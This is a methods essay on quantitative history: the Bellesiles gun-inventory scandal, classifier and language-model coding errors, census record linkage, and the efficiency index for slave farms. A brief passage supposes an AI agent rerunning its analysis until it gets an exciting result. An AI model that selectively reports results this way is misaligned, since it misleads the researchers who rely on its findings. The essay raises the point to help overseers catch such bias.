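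Bellesiles used many kinds of evidence, but the numbers reviewers repeated came from probate inventories, the lists of belongings appraisers drew up after a death. He said he had examined more than 11,000. For 1765 to 1790, he reported that only 14.7 per cent listed a gun, and that on the frontier more than half of the guns listed were broken or defective. His main table gave percentages but not the number of inventories behind each one. He had kept his tallies in pencil on legal pads, and he said a flood in his office had destroyed most of them.

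James Lindgren, a law professor at Northwestern University, and Justin Heather recounted what they could in *Counting Guns in Early America* (2002). Their sources included a national sample of inventories from 1774 published by the economic historian Alice Hanson Jones. In that sample, 54 per cent of the 813 itemised inventories of men's estates listed a gun. Across eight collections, the figure for men ranged from 50 to 73 per cent. Even among women's inventories from 1774, 18 per cent listed a gun, a higher rate than Bellesiles had reported for his whole sample.

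Lindgren and Heather could check Bellesiles's counts most closely for Providence, Rhode Island, where the early inventories were in print. They found that he had misclassified more than 60 per cent of them. He had counted women as men, which lowers the apparent share of men with guns. He also said that appraisers had described more than half of the guns as old or broken, but they had described fewer than a tenth that way. For San Francisco, he cited inventories from an archive that had apparently burned after the 1906 earthquake.

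In one of their checks, which needed no archive, Lindgren and Heather showed that Bellesiles's national average was impossible given his own regional ones. A national percentage is an average of the regional percentages, weighted by the number of inventories from each region. Suppose the percentages in three regions are 14, 16 and 18, and each region supplied at least a quarter of the inventories. The national figure is lowest if the first region supplied half of them, which gives 15.5 per cent, so a reported 14.7 would have to be wrong. Lindgren and Heather used the same reasoning with the sample sizes they could establish.

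The recount also showed that inventories often left out things people owned. Only 79 per cent of the men's inventories in the 1774 sample listed any clothes, and only 30 per cent listed cash. Most of the men with no clothes listed presumably owned some, so an inventory that lists no gun is weak evidence that the man had none. The 54 per cent figure is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate gun ownership among the men in the sample.

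Emory asked three historians from other universities to investigate. In their report, which Emory released in October 2002, they blamed much of the trouble on carelessness and did not find that Bellesiles had deliberately made up his probate research as a whole. But they did find "evidence of falsification" in the main table. Bellesiles had left the years 1774 to 1776 out of a column labelled 1765–1790 without telling readers, which excluded Jones's much higher figures. He denied fabricating anything, and resigned from Emory. Columbia University withdrew the Bancroft Prize that December, the first time it had done so, and his publisher, Knopf, dropped the book soon after. Two years had passed since publication, and because there was no spreadsheet, much of the critics' work had gone into reconstructing one. An AI agent could have stored a row for each inventory with its county, its date,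 the appraiser's words and the code, and Lindgren and Heather could then have started with the recount.

### Small error rates and rare categories

AI systems do not tire, but they make different mistakes from those of a historian counting by hand. The effect of these mistakes depends heavily on how common the thing being counted is.

Two numbers describe how well a coder, human or machine, sorts documents into "yes" and "no". Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the coder marks as yes. Specificity is the share of all other documents that the coder correctly marks as no. If p is the true share of cases, the share the coder reports is:

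observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose researchers use a model to find arson cases in 10,000 court records, of which 200, or 2 per cent, are arson cases. The model's sensitivity is 95 per cent, so it correctly labels 190 of the 200. Its specificity is 97 per cent, so it wrongly labels 3 per cent of the other 9,800 as arson, which adds 294 false cases. The resulting count is 484, or 4.8 per cent of the records. This is more than twice the true share, and about three in five of the counted cases are not arson.

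The model classifies 97 per cent of the documents correctly, so an overall accuracy score would not reveal the overcount. A program that answered "no" every time would score 98 per cent. Almost all of the error comes from false positives, because documents without arson outnumber those with it by 49 to 1. A historian who had read in older books that arson made up 2 per cent of cases could take the model's 4.8 per cent as proof that the consensus was wrong.

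Anyone who knows the two error rates can turn the formula round:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0484 − 0.03) ÷ 0.92 = 0.02, the right answer. But a small error in the assumed specificity can change the result a lot. If the analyst believes that specificity is 96 per cent when it is really 97, the corrected share is 0.9 per cent, less than half the true figure. If the analyst assumes 95 per cent, the corrected share is negative.

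As with selection bias, comparing groups helps only if the error is the same in both. If arson's true share stayed at 2 per cent for a century, but clerks' handwriting improved enough to raise the model's specificity from 97 to 99 per cent, the reported share would fall from 4.8 to 2.9 per cent. The analyst would see a 40 per cent decline in arson that was due entirely to clearer handwriting.

### Coding by language models

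Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often errors like these change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 tasks from published social science in which people had already sorted texts into categories. In one, people had sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economically left-wing and right-wing. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses comparing two groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos had more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

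They tested every hypothesis first with the human labels and then with labels from 18 language models, giving each model at least five versions of the instructions. This took 13 million labels and 1.4 million regressions. They used the conventional threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05, and treated the result from the human labels as correct. A model's labels could then mislead a researcher by producing a difference that the human labels did not show, missing one that they did show, or reversing its direction.

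| Source of the labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column is a share of the hypotheses with no real difference, and the next two are shares of the hypotheses with a real difference. The overall risk weights the two kinds of hypothesis equally. Random labels almost never produce a false difference, because they contain no pattern. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, produced false differences about three times as often as random labels did, which suggests that its mistakes were not spread evenly over the texts.

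These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the 31 per cent can't be taken as the error rate of an agent today. The measure is also strict. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, that counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two estimates may be almost identical. Baumann and colleagues found that errors were most common near the significance threshold, where the rate of false differences approached 70 per cent. But errors also occurred further away, and even when a model's labels showed a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by at least 40 per cent on average.

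High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and instructions scored 93 per cent on a standard measure of labelling quality and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This is consistent with the arson example, because a score for the whole collection does not show whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one of the groups being compared. Agreement among human coders had no significant correlation with the risk of a wrong conclusion, so choosing tasks on which people agreed did not help.

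Baumann and colleagues also asked what a dishonest researcher could do by trying every combination of model and instructions and keeping the most convenient one. At least one combination produced a significant result for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference, and a significant result in the opposite direction for 68 per cent of the real differences. Using only the seven best models, the researcher could still find a false difference in about 70 per cent of cases.

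Detailed instructions were hardly safer than brief ones, and including examples made little difference. Together these two choices accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in risk. Yet rewording an instruction could still change a particular result, because each wording leads to slightly different mistakes even though no style of instruction is reliably better. It therefore helps an overseer to see the result under several other equally reasonable prompts, while an assurance that the agent's prompt was careful adds little.

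### Correcting the codes with a random sample

A more direct remedy is for people to code a random sample of the documents by hand. They can then measure the model's average mistake on the sample and subtract it from the model's figure for the whole archive:

corrected share = model's share in all documents + average of (human code − model code) in the sample

In the arson example, suppose that historians code 1,000 records drawn at random, of which the model has marked 48 as arson. The historians accept 19 of those and find one that the model missed, for a total of 20. The average difference is (20 − 48) ÷ 1,000, or −2.8 percentage points. Subtracting 2.8 from the model's 4.8 per cent gives 2.0. The correction works even if the model's errors are systematic or differ across groups, as long as the historians code correctly and every document had a known chance of being in the sample. It fails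 if they pick records that look interesting, or that were hard for the model to classify, without adjusting for that selection.

A corrected estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the model. In this example, the standard error of the corrected share is about 0.54 percentage points, but it would be about 0.44 if the historians used only their own count of 20 cases in 1,000. The model produces so many false positives in this rare category that subtracting them adds more noise than its 10,000 readings remove. Methods that give the model's codes less weight can reduce the error, and the best weight here would bring it down to about 0.35.

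Baumann and colleagues found much the same in their experiments. When they replaced some of the models' labels with human ones, the rate of false differences remained at 30 per cent or more. One correction method reduced it to about the intended 5 per cent with only 100 human labels, but corrected analyses missed many more real differences, in the worst case by 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model gave about 10 per cent false differences. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20 per cent, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

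Baumann and colleagues recommend relying on the human sample or on corrected estimates for claims of a new discovery. A claim to overturn a consensus counts as one, since a false positive would replace a sound consensus with a mistake. Their advice would be different for searching an archive for every mention of a rare event, where missing cases is the greater worry and a person can check each hit.

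### The direction of the errors

Using 200 people instead of 129 made Barrow look less violent. Reading the empty column in the Nashville census as a zero made owners look less exploitative. In Providence, counting women as men and sound guns as broken both made guns look scarcer. *Reckoning with Slavery*, which Sutch wrote with four others, argued that this kind of pattern ran through all of *Time on the Cross*. In a passage Sutch later quoted, it said the mistakes it had found "all seem to work in favor of" Fogel and Engerman's reinterpretation.

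If mistakes are honest and independent, each should be about as likely to hurt a thesis as to help it. The chance that twelve such mistakes would all help it is (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. An imperfect pattern can also be suspicious, because ten or more of the twelve would help the thesis by luck only about 2 per cent of the time.

That calculation assumes that critics were equally likely to find both kinds of mistake, but critics who believe a thesis is wrong tend to examine the numbers that support it. Suppose a book has equal numbers of helpful and harmful errors, but its critics are three times as likely to find a helpful one. Each error they find then has a 75 per cent chance of being helpful, and the chance that all twelve are is 0.75¹², or about 3 per cent. If they are nine times as likely to find a helpful one, the chance rises to 28 per cent. If they look only for helpful errors, all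 twelve will be helpful whatever the mix of errors in the book.

*Reckoning with Slavery* falls between these cases. It tried to check every important calculation, which should have turned up errors of both kinds. But it also chose which calculations were important, and it disputed the conclusions of the book it was checking. The one-sided list is evidence against *Time on the Cross*, but much weaker evidence than the figure of 1 in 4,096 implies.

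The mistakes may not be independent either. The wrong population for Barrow's plantation lowered the average number of whippings and also raised the share of people who escaped them. A critic could count these as two errors, but both came from one mistake by Fogel and Engerman. If a dozen errors go back to four decisions, each equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that all twelve favor the thesis is 1 in 16. This matters even more for AI coding. A model that codes "old gun" as "broken gun" will do so in every inventory, so its thousands of errors in the same direction should count as one independent error.

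Even a fair test with a clear result would not prove dishonesty. Researchers usually recheck a surprising number that hurts their thesis, but often move on when the number is welcome. The mistakes that survive therefore mostly favor the thesis, even though the researcher never meant to deceive anyone. An AI agent told to look for evidence against a consensus may behave the same way, rerunning its code when the result is dull and stopping when it is exciting.

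An overseer can avoid the critics' problem by choosing which figures to check before anyone knows which are wrong, for instance by drawing them at random from the report. The person or second AI system that recalculates them should have the sources and definitions but not the thesis. After the figures are corrected, and not before, someone marks which way each error had pushed the conclusion.

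## Linking one person across several records

To find out whether labourers' sons became labourers, a historian needs the father's occupation from one census and the grown son's from a later one. The records have no identity numbers, so the historian has to decide which man in the second census is the boy in the first. Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019) give a real example in *Automated Linking of Historical Data*. The 1915 Iowa census lists Paul Coulter, aged 3, born in Kansas. The 1940 federal census lists Paul Coater, 28, and Paul Courter, 29, both born in Kansas. Either man could be Coulter, or neither, since Coulter may have died or left the country.

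Choosing the wrong record creates a false match, which is harder to spot than a coding error because both census pages may be perfectly transcribed and the resulting row of data looks like any other.

### From two lists to one

Linkers begin by cleaning the names. They strip out punctuation, turn Ben into Benjamin, and sometimes replace each name with a code for its sound. One such system, Soundex, gives Smith, Smyth and Smythe the same code, S530. It does not help with Coulter, because the three Pauls' surnames get different codes (C436, C360 and C636). Sound codes can also give different names the same code, as Soundex does with Meyer and Moore. *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (Bailey, Cole and colleagues, 2020) found that using Soundex instead of the original spellings raised the rate of false matches by about a third on average.

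Some cleaning is hard to avoid, though. Enumerators counted St. Louis twice in 1880, and nearly 46 per cent of first names differ between the two counts. Two organisations that transcribed the same pages of the 1940 census disagreed on a quarter of the last names.

The second step, blocking, limits which pairs the computer compares. Two files of 100,000 people contain ten billion possible pairs, so linkers usually compare only people of the same sex and birthplace. If one record gives the wrong birthplace, the computer never compares it with its true match. In the St. Louis counts, 8 per cent of birthplaces disagreed. Historians who linked by hand used to look for people in the same county or township in the next census. This made the search manageable but missed everyone who had moved, which is a serious problem in a study of mobility.

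Linkers then compare the records field by field. For names, many use the Jaro-Winkler distance, which runs from 0 for identical names to 1 for names with nothing in common, and is smaller when the first letters match. Courter is 0.07 from Coulter, and Coater is 0.12 from it. One method from Abramitzky and colleagues uses a cutoff of 0.1, which would keep Courter and drop Coater. It would also separate Smith from Smyth, which are 0.11 apart.

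Courter has the closer spelling, but Coater has exactly the right age. The linker therefore needs a score that combines spelling and age, and a rule for which scores are good enough to accept. In this case the person linking by hand chose Coater and an automated method chose Courter, and nobody knows which was right.

### The Fellegi-Sunter weight

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) showed how to put different kinds of evidence on one scale. Each field needs two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person, and the second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. If the field agrees, the pair gains log2(m/u) points. If it disagrees, the pair gains log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)) points, which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong together.

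Agreement on a rare name counts for more than agreement on a common one. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage* (Asher, Resnick and colleagues, 2020) compares Jana with Jane, which is about eight times as common in the United States. Each halving of a name's frequency adds one point, so agreement on "Jana" is worth three points more than agreement on "Jane". The weight of a disagreement depends mainly on how reliable the field is, as the Australian Bureau of Statistics explains, so a mismatch on a well-recorded field such as sex counts heavily against a pair.

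The table below uses estimates from *Evaluation of record linkage of mortality data*, which linked deaths recorded by a South African health survey to the national register. The pair in the last column is invented.

| Field | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees | Invented pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.810 | 0.016 | 5.68 | −2.37 | agrees |
| Year of birth | 0.809 | 0.016 | 5.62 | −2.36 | agrees |
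| Month of birth | 0.690 | 0.087 | 2.99 | −1.56 | agrees |
| Day of birth | 0.628 | 0.035 | 4.17 | −1.37 | disagrees |
| Village | 0.606 | 0.008 | 6.19 | −1.33 | disagrees |

The pair scores 5.68 + 5.62 + 2.99 − 1.37 − 1.33 = 11.59. This pattern is therefore 2^11.59, or about 3,100, times as likely if the two records describe one person as it is if they describe two different people.

The chance that the match is correct also depends on how many candidates there were. If the block holds 10,000 people and exactly one is the right person, the odds before comparing any fields are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 3,100 gives odds of about 0.31 to 1, or a 24 per cent chance that the match is correct. If the village had agreed as well, the score would have been 19.11 and the chance about 98 per cent. An AI agent that reports only "surname, birth year and birth month all match" therefore leaves out the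 number an overseer most needs, which is how many other candidates there were.

Fellegi and Sunter sorted pairs of records into links, non-links and possible links for a person to review. Their method can also give partial credit when two entries are similar but not identical. In a Government of Canada example with four levels of agreement on first names, the weights are 9.0, 6.7, 1.7 and −8.4.

Adding the points assumes that, among matching pairs of records and among non-matching pairs, agreement on one field doesn't change the chance of agreement on another. Asher and colleagues point out that two different people called Mary are almost certainly the same sex, so counting both name and sex in full exaggerates the evidence. Counting both surname and village in full would also exaggerate it wherever relatives live near each other.

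### Rules, training data and language models

The best-known linking method in American economic history uses fixed rules instead of weights. Ran Abramitzky, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson start with people whose combination of name, birthplace and birth year is unique in the first census. They look for one person in the second census who matches on all three. If nobody does, they allow the birth year to differ by one, and then by two. If two people fit equally well, they leave the record unlinked. The current version also searches from the second census to the first, and keeps only the links found in both directions.

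This method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it often drops people with common names such as John Smith. A stricter version requires the name to be unique within two years on either side.

Other methods learn from data how much weight to give spelling relative to age. The expectation-maximization (EM) method uses patterns in the data to sort pairs of records into likely matches and likely non-matches, without any examples of correct matches. In James Feigenbaum's machine-learning method, people link a sample by hand and a statistical model learns which differences they overlooked, so it also reproduces their mistakes. The model accepts a match if its score is high enough and sufficiently better than the runner-up's.

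Family historians have supplied much more training data. Users of the genealogy site FamilySearch attach census records to the profiles of their ancestors, and two records attached to the same profile make a link. The Census Tree project started with more than 317 million of these links, trained a model on them and added links from other projects. Many earlier projects linked only men, because women usually changed their surnames when they married. But a descendant may know a great-grandmother's maiden name, which the census does not give, and nearly half of the Census Tree's links are for women.

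Buckles, Haws and colleagues report in *Breakthroughs in Historical Record Linking Using Genealogy Data* that the Census Tree links 69 to 86 per cent of men and 58 to 79 per cent of women between neighbouring censuses. These are match rates, which count wrong links as well as right ones. Bailey and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that pairs people at random, which could have a perfect match rate and a sample that looks just like the population.

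Language models need no training links. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) introduces EnsembleLink, which uses a language model's numerical representations of text and spelling comparisons to shortlist candidates and then pick the most likely one. EnsembleLink did better than an earlier tool built on proprietary language models at linking names in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English versions.

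A model's general knowledge is useful for linking records because it may include the fact that two very different strings are the same name. It is much less useful for choosing between two John Smiths born in Ohio in 1850, whose entries may be identical. A high score on matching translated company names is therefore weak evidence of how well the same tool will link people in a nineteenth-century census.

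### How often the links are wrong

Linkage accuracy has two measures. Precision is the share of links that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the method finds. Accepting weaker matches usually raises recall and lowers precision.

Bailey and colleagues tested several methods for linking the birth certificates of 42,869 boys born in Ohio and North Carolina to the 1940 census. Two trained people had reviewed the candidate matches for each boy, and three more did so when the first two disagreed. When an automated method chose a different man, reviewers looked at both choices and some close alternatives without knowing which was which.

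| Method | Boys linked | Precision | Boys linked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 45% | 96% | 43% |
| Uncommon names only (Ferrie 1996) | 28% | 75% | 21% |
| Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson's rules | 42% | 68% | 29% |
| Feigenbaum's model, trained on these boys | 52% | 71% | 37% |
| EM, strict cutoffs | 28% | 85% | 24% |
| EM, looser cutoffs | 46% | 63% | 29% |

The last column is the match rate multiplied by the precision. It understates recall because no method could have found the roughly 15 per cent of boys who had died, emigrated or been missed by the census.

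Abramitzky and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They had a team at Brigham Young University use their rules to link the 1910 and 1920 censuses, which produced about 11 million links. FamilySearch users had also linked 3.39 million of these men, and the two sets of links agreed 95 per cent of the time. With the EM method, agreement rose to almost 98 per cent. In a second test, on Union Army veterans, strict methods found only 10 to 30 per cent of the true matches, and 5 to 10 per cent of the matches they made were false. Looser methods found 50 to 60 per cent of the true matches, but 15 to 30 per cent of the matches they made were false.

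Much of the gap between 5 per cent and 32 per cent may come from who was in each test. A man whom FamilySearch users have found in both censuses was alive and in the country for the second one. Suppose that 60 of 100 men in the 1910 census also appear in the 1920 census. A method links 40 of those 60, getting 38 right, and links 10 of the other 40 men to somebody with a similar name. The share of false links is 2 in 40, or 5 per cent, if the test covers only men who appear in both censuses, but 12 in 50, or 24 per cent, if it covers everyone. Abramitzky and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in the Iowa data. When they tried to link everyone, and counted any link the human linkers had not made as false, precision fell to 85 per cent on average and 70 per cent at worst.

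They also objected to the birth-certificate test, arguing that human linkers can be wrong and that Bailey and colleagues had treated a computer's link as false whenever people had left the boy unlinked. The published procedure was fairer than they described, because reviewers could accept the computer's choice on a second look. But the reviewers had instructions to reject any link they were not completely sure of, so some correct links probably did count as errors.

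Bailey and colleagues used artificial data to test whether human prejudice against computers could explain the false matches. They added misspellings to real records and rounded the ages, so they knew every true match. False matches still ranged from roughly 11 to 33 per cent, which prejudice cannot explain, though the exact figures could be off because the misspellings were simulated.

Careful hand linking is too slow and expensive for most projects. The project that produced the Union Army links, which Robert Fogel led from 1992, took twenty years and several large grants. Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that two people would need more than 30 years to link all 40 million men in the 1900 census to another census. Their own hand linkers, who saw only names, ages and birthplaces, did no better than the software, and about 25 per cent of their matches were false. The genealogists' advantage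 came largely from having more documents, and an AI agent that can search pension files and obituaries might have the same advantage.

### How false matches make a society look mobile

Economists often measure mobility by the slope of a line that predicts sons' incomes from their fathers'. A slope of zero means a father's income doesn't help predict his son's, and a higher slope means the society is less mobile.

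If a link is false, it pairs a father with somebody else's son. In the simplest case their incomes are unrelated, so the slope among false links is zero. Suppose that a share p of the links are false, and that fathers' incomes have the same average and spread in the true and false groups. The measured slope is then a weighted average of the two:

measured slope = (1 − p) × true slope + p × 0 = (1 − p) × true slope

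If the true slope is 0.50 and 25 per cent of matches are false, the measured slope is 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375. Adding more records does not correct this, because the same share of the extra links is false.

This can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose the slope today is 0.45, from a survey that asked men about their fathers and so needed no linking. If the true historical slope was 0.50, society has become slightly more mobile. But an analyst who compares 0.45 with the measured historical slope of 0.375 will report that society has become less mobile.

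Bailey and colleagues checked how closely real links follow the formula. With the hand-linked sons, the slope was 0.24, meaning that a father's wage 10 per cent above average went with a son's wage about 2.4 per cent above average. One method had 20 per cent false matches, so by the formula its slope should have been 0.80 × 0.24 = 0.19, but its actual slope was within 0.01 of 0.24.

The false matches in that sample had a slope of 0.15, so they were not random, perhaps because boys with similar names from the same state tended to have similar backgrounds. The families that were easiest to link correctly also seem to have been less mobile than average. An analyst who tried to correct an estimate of about 0.24 by dividing it by 0.80 would have got 0.30, which is too high.

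The worst methods behaved more as the formula predicts. One of them, which split the weight equally among all tied candidates, had 69 per cent false matches and a slope of 0.11. The standard methods lowered the slope less, though Bailey and colleagues give two figures for the largest drop, 29 per cent in the abstract of the journal article and 20 per cent in their manuscript. After they removed the false matches, the methods gave nearly the same slope, about 0.23.

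Abramitzky and colleagues concluded that the choice of linking method rarely matters. In their Iowa data, the slopes on fathers' incomes ranged from 0.15 to 0.20, and they judged that no study's main conclusion would change. That is reasonable if the question is whether fathers' incomes mattered at all. But 0.15 is 25 per cent below 0.20, and a difference that large could easily change whether one period appears more mobile than another.

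False matches usually weaken evidence that one thing affected another, so a study that finds such an effect has found it despite them. But each false match makes a claim that something did not matter, or that people escaped their origins, look better supported.

### Was nineteenth-century America unusually mobile?

In *A Tale of Two Labor Markets*, the economists Jason Long and Joseph Ferrie used linked censuses to test the old belief that America offered exceptional opportunity. They followed 23,000 British and American fathers and sons and found that the United States was substantially more mobile than Britain through 1900, but that the two countries were about equal by the late twentieth century.

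The argument that followed was mostly about farmers. In *Intergenerational Occupational Mobility in Britain and the U.S. since 1850*, Xie and Killewald (2013) criticised the quality of the data but objected mainly to Long and Ferrie's measure of mobility. Farming shrank from a very common occupation in 1880 to a rare one in 1973. Xie and Killewald argued that the measure handled this change badly, and that the whole decline in American mobility came from the result for farmers.

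As an invented example, suppose that in the earlier period 60 of every 100 farmers' sons became farmers, and 20 of every 100 other sons did. The odds of farming were 60 to 40 for farmers' sons and 20 to 80 for the others, so the odds ratio was 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6. In the later period, 15 of every 100 farmers' sons and 1 of every 100 other sons became farmers, which gives an odds ratio of about 17.5. By this measure, the link between fathers' and sons' occupations was much stronger in the later period, even though 85 per cent of farmers' sons did not become farmers, compared with 40 per cent earlier.

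Both descriptions are true. Relative mobility compares the chances of sons from different backgrounds, and in the later period almost nobody became a farmer unless his father was one. Total mobility counts how many sons had a different occupation from their fathers. Anyone writing a headline that "mobility fell" has to specify which kind of mobility they mean.

In a second comment on the same article, Hout and Guest (2013) reanalysed Long and Ferrie's data and found that the association between fathers' and sons' occupations was quite similar across the two countries and over time. Long and Ferrie (2013) replied that total mobility mattered as well as relative mobility, but thought that much in Hout and Guest's analysis supported the original findings. FORRT's database of replications records both comments as mixed results.

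False matches could still have distorted the comparison. The historical figures came from linked censuses, while the modern ones came from a survey in which men reported their fathers' jobs. Linking errors would therefore make only the earlier period look more mobile than it was, creating an apparent decline in mobility like the one Long and Ferrie reported.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness if links are worse in one of them. Abramitzky and colleagues found that nineteenth-century America was more mobile than Norway with all four linking methods they tried. But Norwegian censuses divided fewer than two million people among about 500 birthplaces, while American ones gave only the state or foreign country, so a linker using birthplace would have far fewer wrong candidates in Norway. Norwegians also had less variety in first names and more changeable surnames, which makes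 linking harder. Using the same four methods on both countries does not show which effect was larger.

The economist Zachary Ward addressed measurement error by observing the same father in more than one census. A man may have reported an unusual job one year, or a clerk may have miscoded his job. If the errors in different years are unrelated, averaging the observations reduces the error. Suppose errors in fathers' status have half the variance of true status. With one observation, the slope shrinks to 1 ÷ 1.5, or two-thirds, of its true value. Averaging two observations halves the error variance, so the slope is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 per cent, of its true value.

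These errors compound the ones from linking. If a quarter of the links are false and noise reduces the slope to two-thirds of its true value, a true slope of 0.50 for the inheritance of status comes out as 0.75 × 0.667 × 0.50 = 0.25, half what it should be.

Ward's later estimates also include Black families, whom earlier long-run studies mostly left out. When fathers in one group are held down and their sons are too, the gap between groups is part of how status passes from father to son, and a sample of white families cannot show it. Bailey and colleagues report that Ward's corrections suggest American mobility may have risen over the twentieth century. This would reverse an earlier finding that better data had seemed to establish. I would give the claim more weight than another analysis of the same links because it addresses two known sources of bias that both pushed in the same direction.

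### Who fails to be linked

A sample with no false matches can still suffer from selection bias if some people are easier to link than others. None of the methods that Bailey and colleagues tested produced a representative sample. Most favoured boys with longer names, who tended to come from richer families. Among Union Army veterans, literate and taller men were slightly more likely to be linked. In one cautious set of links between the 1870 and 1880 censuses, the match rate was 12 per cent for native-born white people, 6 per cent for African Americans and 3 per cent for white immigrants.

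Researchers try to correct this by reweighting, which counts people from under-linked groups more heavily. In a town with 900 native-born white residents and 100 Black residents, the 1870–1880 rates would produce a linked sample of 108 white people and 6 Black people, so the Black share would fall from 10 per cent to about 5. Each linked person then gets a weight of one divided by their group's match rate. The weights are 8.3 for white residents and 16.7 for Black residents, which bring the totals back to 900 and 100.

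Weighting corrects the proportions, but six people now represent a hundred. If those six were easier to link because they owned land and had not moved, the weighted results will make the whole group look as fortunate as they were. A false match among the six counts as nearly 17 people. In the birth-certificate study, the strict EM method had the fewest false matches of any automated method, but its slope was still 20 per cent too low. Reweighting removed about half of that shortfall.

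### People the census did not name

Reweighting cannot correct for the absence of a group with no linked records. Enslaved people before 1865 are close to this case, because the slave schedules of 1850 and 1860 mostly left out their names.

The age, sex and colour on those schedules identify almost nobody. A hypothetical county has 5,000 enslaved people. Half are women, a tenth are within two years of a given age, and 82 per cent have the same recorded colour. Even if the clerks never made a mistake, about 205 people would fit the description of one woman. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, perfect agreement on all three fields scores less than five points.

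The owner's name narrows the search. A woman of 20 on a plantation in 1850 should be about 30 on the same plantation's list in 1860, if she was still there. If her owner had sold her, given her to a married daughter or sent her to Texas, she would be missing from that list, and a researcher may link her to another woman of about the right age. A researcher who used such links to study how often enslaved people were sold would wrongly conclude that they hardly ever were, because the method can find only those who stayed. The Parker-Gallman sample avoids this problem because it links farms rather than people, and does so across the schedules of a single year.

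Bills of sale, estate inventories and shipping lists usually gave a first name, which let researchers follow 568 people through two sales in New Orleans, but few gave a surname. The 1870 census was the first to list most freed people by name, and by then some had taken a former owner's surname while others had chosen a different one. Recorded ages were often guesses. Depositors' records from the Freedman's Savings Bank and the pension files of Black soldiers sometimes name a person's parents or former owner, which can help link the earlier records to the census. These sources cover people who had savings or had served in the army, so the linked sample is again selected.

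The Census Tree includes many Black Americans, but census links for a freed family normally begin in 1870. Any mobility study that starts with fathers in the 1850 census therefore leaves out enslaved fathers, no matter how good its linking software is.

An AI agent can easily write a convincing life story across this gap. It might find a Hannah aged 24 in an 1859 inventory and a Hannah aged 35, with the owner's surname, in the same county in 1870. Before accepting that they are the same woman, an overseer should ask for a list of every other Hannah in the county aged 30 to 40, whatever her surname.

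## How the efficiency of slave farming was measured

Once researchers had linked each farm's crops to the people who grew them, Fogel and Engerman could compare what farms produced with what they used. They reported that southern farming was 35 per cent more efficient than northern farming, and that southern farms with slaves were 28 per cent more efficient than southern farms without them. According to Sutch, Fogel long considered the second finding his most important on slavery. Anyone can reproduce the main calculation from the published figures, and the argument that followed was about whether the result measures efficiency.

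### The index

The simplest measure of efficiency is output per worker, but this rises whenever workers get more land or better tools, even if they use them no better than before. Fogel and Engerman instead calculated total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of labour, capital and land. They used the geometric version:

G = Q ÷ (L^0.58 × K^0.17 × T^0.25)

Q is output, L is labour, K is capital and T is land. Each exponent is the share of the output's value that Fogel and Engerman credited to that input, and labour's share is the largest. A farm that grows the same crop with 10 per cent less labour scores about 6 per cent higher.

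Fogel and Engerman's first attempt used printed totals from the 1860 census. The South had 112.9 per cent of the North's farm output, 120.7 per cent of its labour, 53.4 per cent of its capital and 125.7 per cent of its land. After weighting, southern inputs were 106.1 per cent of northern ones. This gives an efficiency index of 106.4 (112.9 ÷ 106.1 × 100), which means the South was only 6 per cent more efficient. Fogel and Engerman then made the corrections below. They published the first index and the last two, and the other three follow from their inputs.

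| Step | South's figure (North = 100) | Index after this step |
|---|---|---|
| First calculation | | 106.4 |
| Allow for lighter southern livestock | output, 112.9 to 102.5 | 96.6 |
| Allow for the age and sex of southern workers | labour, 120.7 to 105.5 | 104.4 |
| Leave out enslaved domestic servants | labour, 105.5 to 93.3 | 112.1 |
| Measure land by its price instead of in acres | land, 125.7 to 50.5 | 140.8 |
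| Refine the southern figures with the Parker-Gallman sample | several | 134.7 |

The livestock correction by itself put the South slightly behind the North. Fogel and Engerman then changed how they measured land, which raised the index by about a quarter, far more than any other step. If they had kept land in acres and made all the other changes, the South's lead would have been roughly 7 per cent instead of 35.

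They tested how much the result depended on the weights. Labour's weight would have had to rise from 0.58 to more than 0.78 to reverse even the first, crude result. After the corrections, no set of weights could reverse it, because the South produced more per unit of labour, of capital and of land. This was a good test of the weights, but it didn't check the input figures, and the land figure mattered much more than the weights.

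### Land by the acre or by the dollar

Acres are a poor measure of land because an acre of swamp counts the same as an acre of ploughed field. Prices allow for soil quality, but they also reflect location. Northern farms were generally closer to railways, which the government had subsidised, and this closeness probably made their land more expensive. Suppose two farms have the same soil, workers and harvest, but one is near a railway and its land costs twice as much. The formula treats the farm near the railway as using twice as much land, so the remote farm appears 19 per cent more efficient (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19).

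A northern farmer would normally have recovered some of the cost of an expensive location, because sending goods to market cost less. But Fogel and Engerman valued every region's crops at the same national prices, which removed most of that benefit from measured output while leaving the location's cost in the land figure.

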